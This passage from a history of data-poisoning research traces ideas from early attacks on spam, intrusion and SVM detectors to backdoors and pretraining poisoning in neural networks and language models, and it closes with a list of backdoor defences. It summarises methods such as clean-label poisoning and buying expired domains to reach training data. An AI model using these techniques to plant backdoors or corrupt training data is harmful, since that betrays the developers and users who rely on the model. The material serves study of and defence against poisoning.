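Some researchers who had poisoned detectors linked their later work to that research. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which Biggio, Nelson and Rubinstein wrote with others, expands on the 2012 attack. It describes poisoning as a danger for classifiers that keep learning from data collected during use, as the detectors did. Biggio and Fabio Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) cites ANTIDOTE and two papers by Kloft and Laskov. Its subtitle, *Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates the field's rise to about 2007, in the middle of the research on detectors.

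### Whether the older methods apply

Chen and colleagues argued that earlier poisoning methods did not directly apply to their problem. Most earlier attacks aimed to make a model worse overall, they wrote, while a backdoor leaves its performance on ordinary inputs intact. They also objected that earlier work assumed too powerful an attacker, such as one who knew the training data or could add unlimited poisoned examples, and that most of it studied traditional learning algorithms rather than deep neural networks.

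These objections fit the SVM attack well, but the first two don't apply to some of the detector attacks. The focused attack on SpamBayes didn't affect other mail, and the attacker needed only a word list for the dictionary attack.

The objection about neural networks is stronger, and Koh and colleagues gave a technical reason for it. Their calculations assume that the defender finds the classifier that best fits the training data. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the best fit, so poison designed for one training run might fail in another that starts from a different random seed. The success of Pallakonda and colleagues' later backdoor in an AI agent varied with the seed.

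That is an argument against reusing the detector researchers' calculations, but it doesn't contradict their broader findings. Souly and colleagues challenge a newer assumption, that attackers control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. They don't argue that the detector work is irrelevant to language models.

### Ideas inherited with a citation

The detector researchers' clearest influence on later work was their terminology. Steinhardt and colleagues took their description of the contest between attacker and defender from Barreno's "causative attack", and they credit Barreno with the term "indiscriminate", as do Koh and colleagues. Language-model researchers also classify attacks in other ways. Hu and colleagues, for example, group them by training stage, because anyone who publishes on the web may get text into the pretraining data, while poisoning a later stage requires access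 that most people lack.

Koh and colleagues credit Cretu and colleagues with introducing the term "data sanitization" to machine learning. Cretu and colleagues' method relied on when each packet arrived, but the five filters that Koh and colleagues later tested ignore time.

Koh and colleagues attacked a filter that assumes clean data varies mainly in a few directions and poison lies outside them. They cite Rubinstein and colleagues for this assumption, and they defeated the filter in much the same way that Rubinstein and colleagues had misled the original PCA detector.

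Later researchers also cited a source for the advice to plan for attackers who know the defence. Steinhardt and colleagues end their paper by quoting Biggio and colleagues, who urged defenders to predict attacks instead of only reacting to them. Steinhardt and colleagues considered even this insufficient, since a defender may fail to think of the best attack, and offered their mathematical limits as a partial remedy.

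### Ideas that researchers reached again

Perdisci and colleagues and Koh and colleagues found that a defence may cope with random errors but fail against poison designed to mislead it. Koh and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper. Carlini and colleagues draw the same contrast in their introduction, noting that neural networks withstand large amounts of random label noise but tiny amounts of adversarial noise can mislead them.

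Correctly labelled poison has a similar history. When Koh and colleagues explain clean-label attacks, they cite papers from 2017 and 2018. One of their examples is an attacker who sends poisoned emails and waits for the defender to label them, which is how Nelson and colleagues had attacked SpamBayes in 2008. They also cite Nelson's paper, but for other points. The name "clean-label" was new, and the later attacks also aimed to make each poisoned example look ordinary to a person, which an email containing an entire dictionary would not have done.

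Carlini and colleagues were right that earlier work on large datasets assumed the attacker had access, but detector researchers had considered how an attacker could reach their own systems' training data. Even the 2012 SVM paper points out that honeypots and online malware collections let attackers supply training data. The idea of buying expired domains has a different documented source, which Carlini and colleagues cite: research on criminals who buy abandoned domains, including those of defunct banks, to exploit the trust that people and programs still place in them.

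Newsome and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had already reported some of their results as counts of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues, who cite Chen but not Newsome, went further than both by varying the amount of clean data. The detector researchers had found fixed counts that followed from the rules of particular learners, and they did not propose a general law.

The resemblance between Polygraph's mislabelled flows and a corrupted reward model is weaker evidence of a connection. None of the five papers in the table cites Perdisci. Rando and Tramèr cite the 2012 SVM paper, but its references would not have led them to Perdisci's work. They could have reached the idea by asking what a dishonest rater might do.

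### Ideas that dropped out

Gradual poisoning was central to the work of Rubinstein and of Kloft and Laskov, but it is a much smaller part of research on large models. The main reason is probably that developers do not pretrain a large model again every week. Souly and colleagues cite neither group, although they test how poison fades during later clean training. Carlini and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an attacker might make imperceptible changes to a source such as Wikipedia over time, but they leave the problem to future work.

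Training methods that limit the influence of poison have also received less attention. When Souly and colleagues review defences against backdoors, they list five types, following a classification from *Sleeper Agents*:

- looking for suspicious inputs
- reconstructing possible triggers
- altering inputs so that a trigger fails
- repairing the model, for example with clean fine-tuning
- examining the model for signs of a backdoor

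All five deal with an already trained model. None resembles ANTIDOTE, which limits the effect of poison during training. Souly and colleagues do recommend more work on filtering data before training.

That list also omits Nelson and colleagues' test of whether each new message harmed a filter. The test takes a lot of computation and requires some data that the defender already trusts. Koh and colleagues pointed out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. They left open whether a small trusted set could stop an attacker without also causing the defender to reject unusual but legitimate examples.
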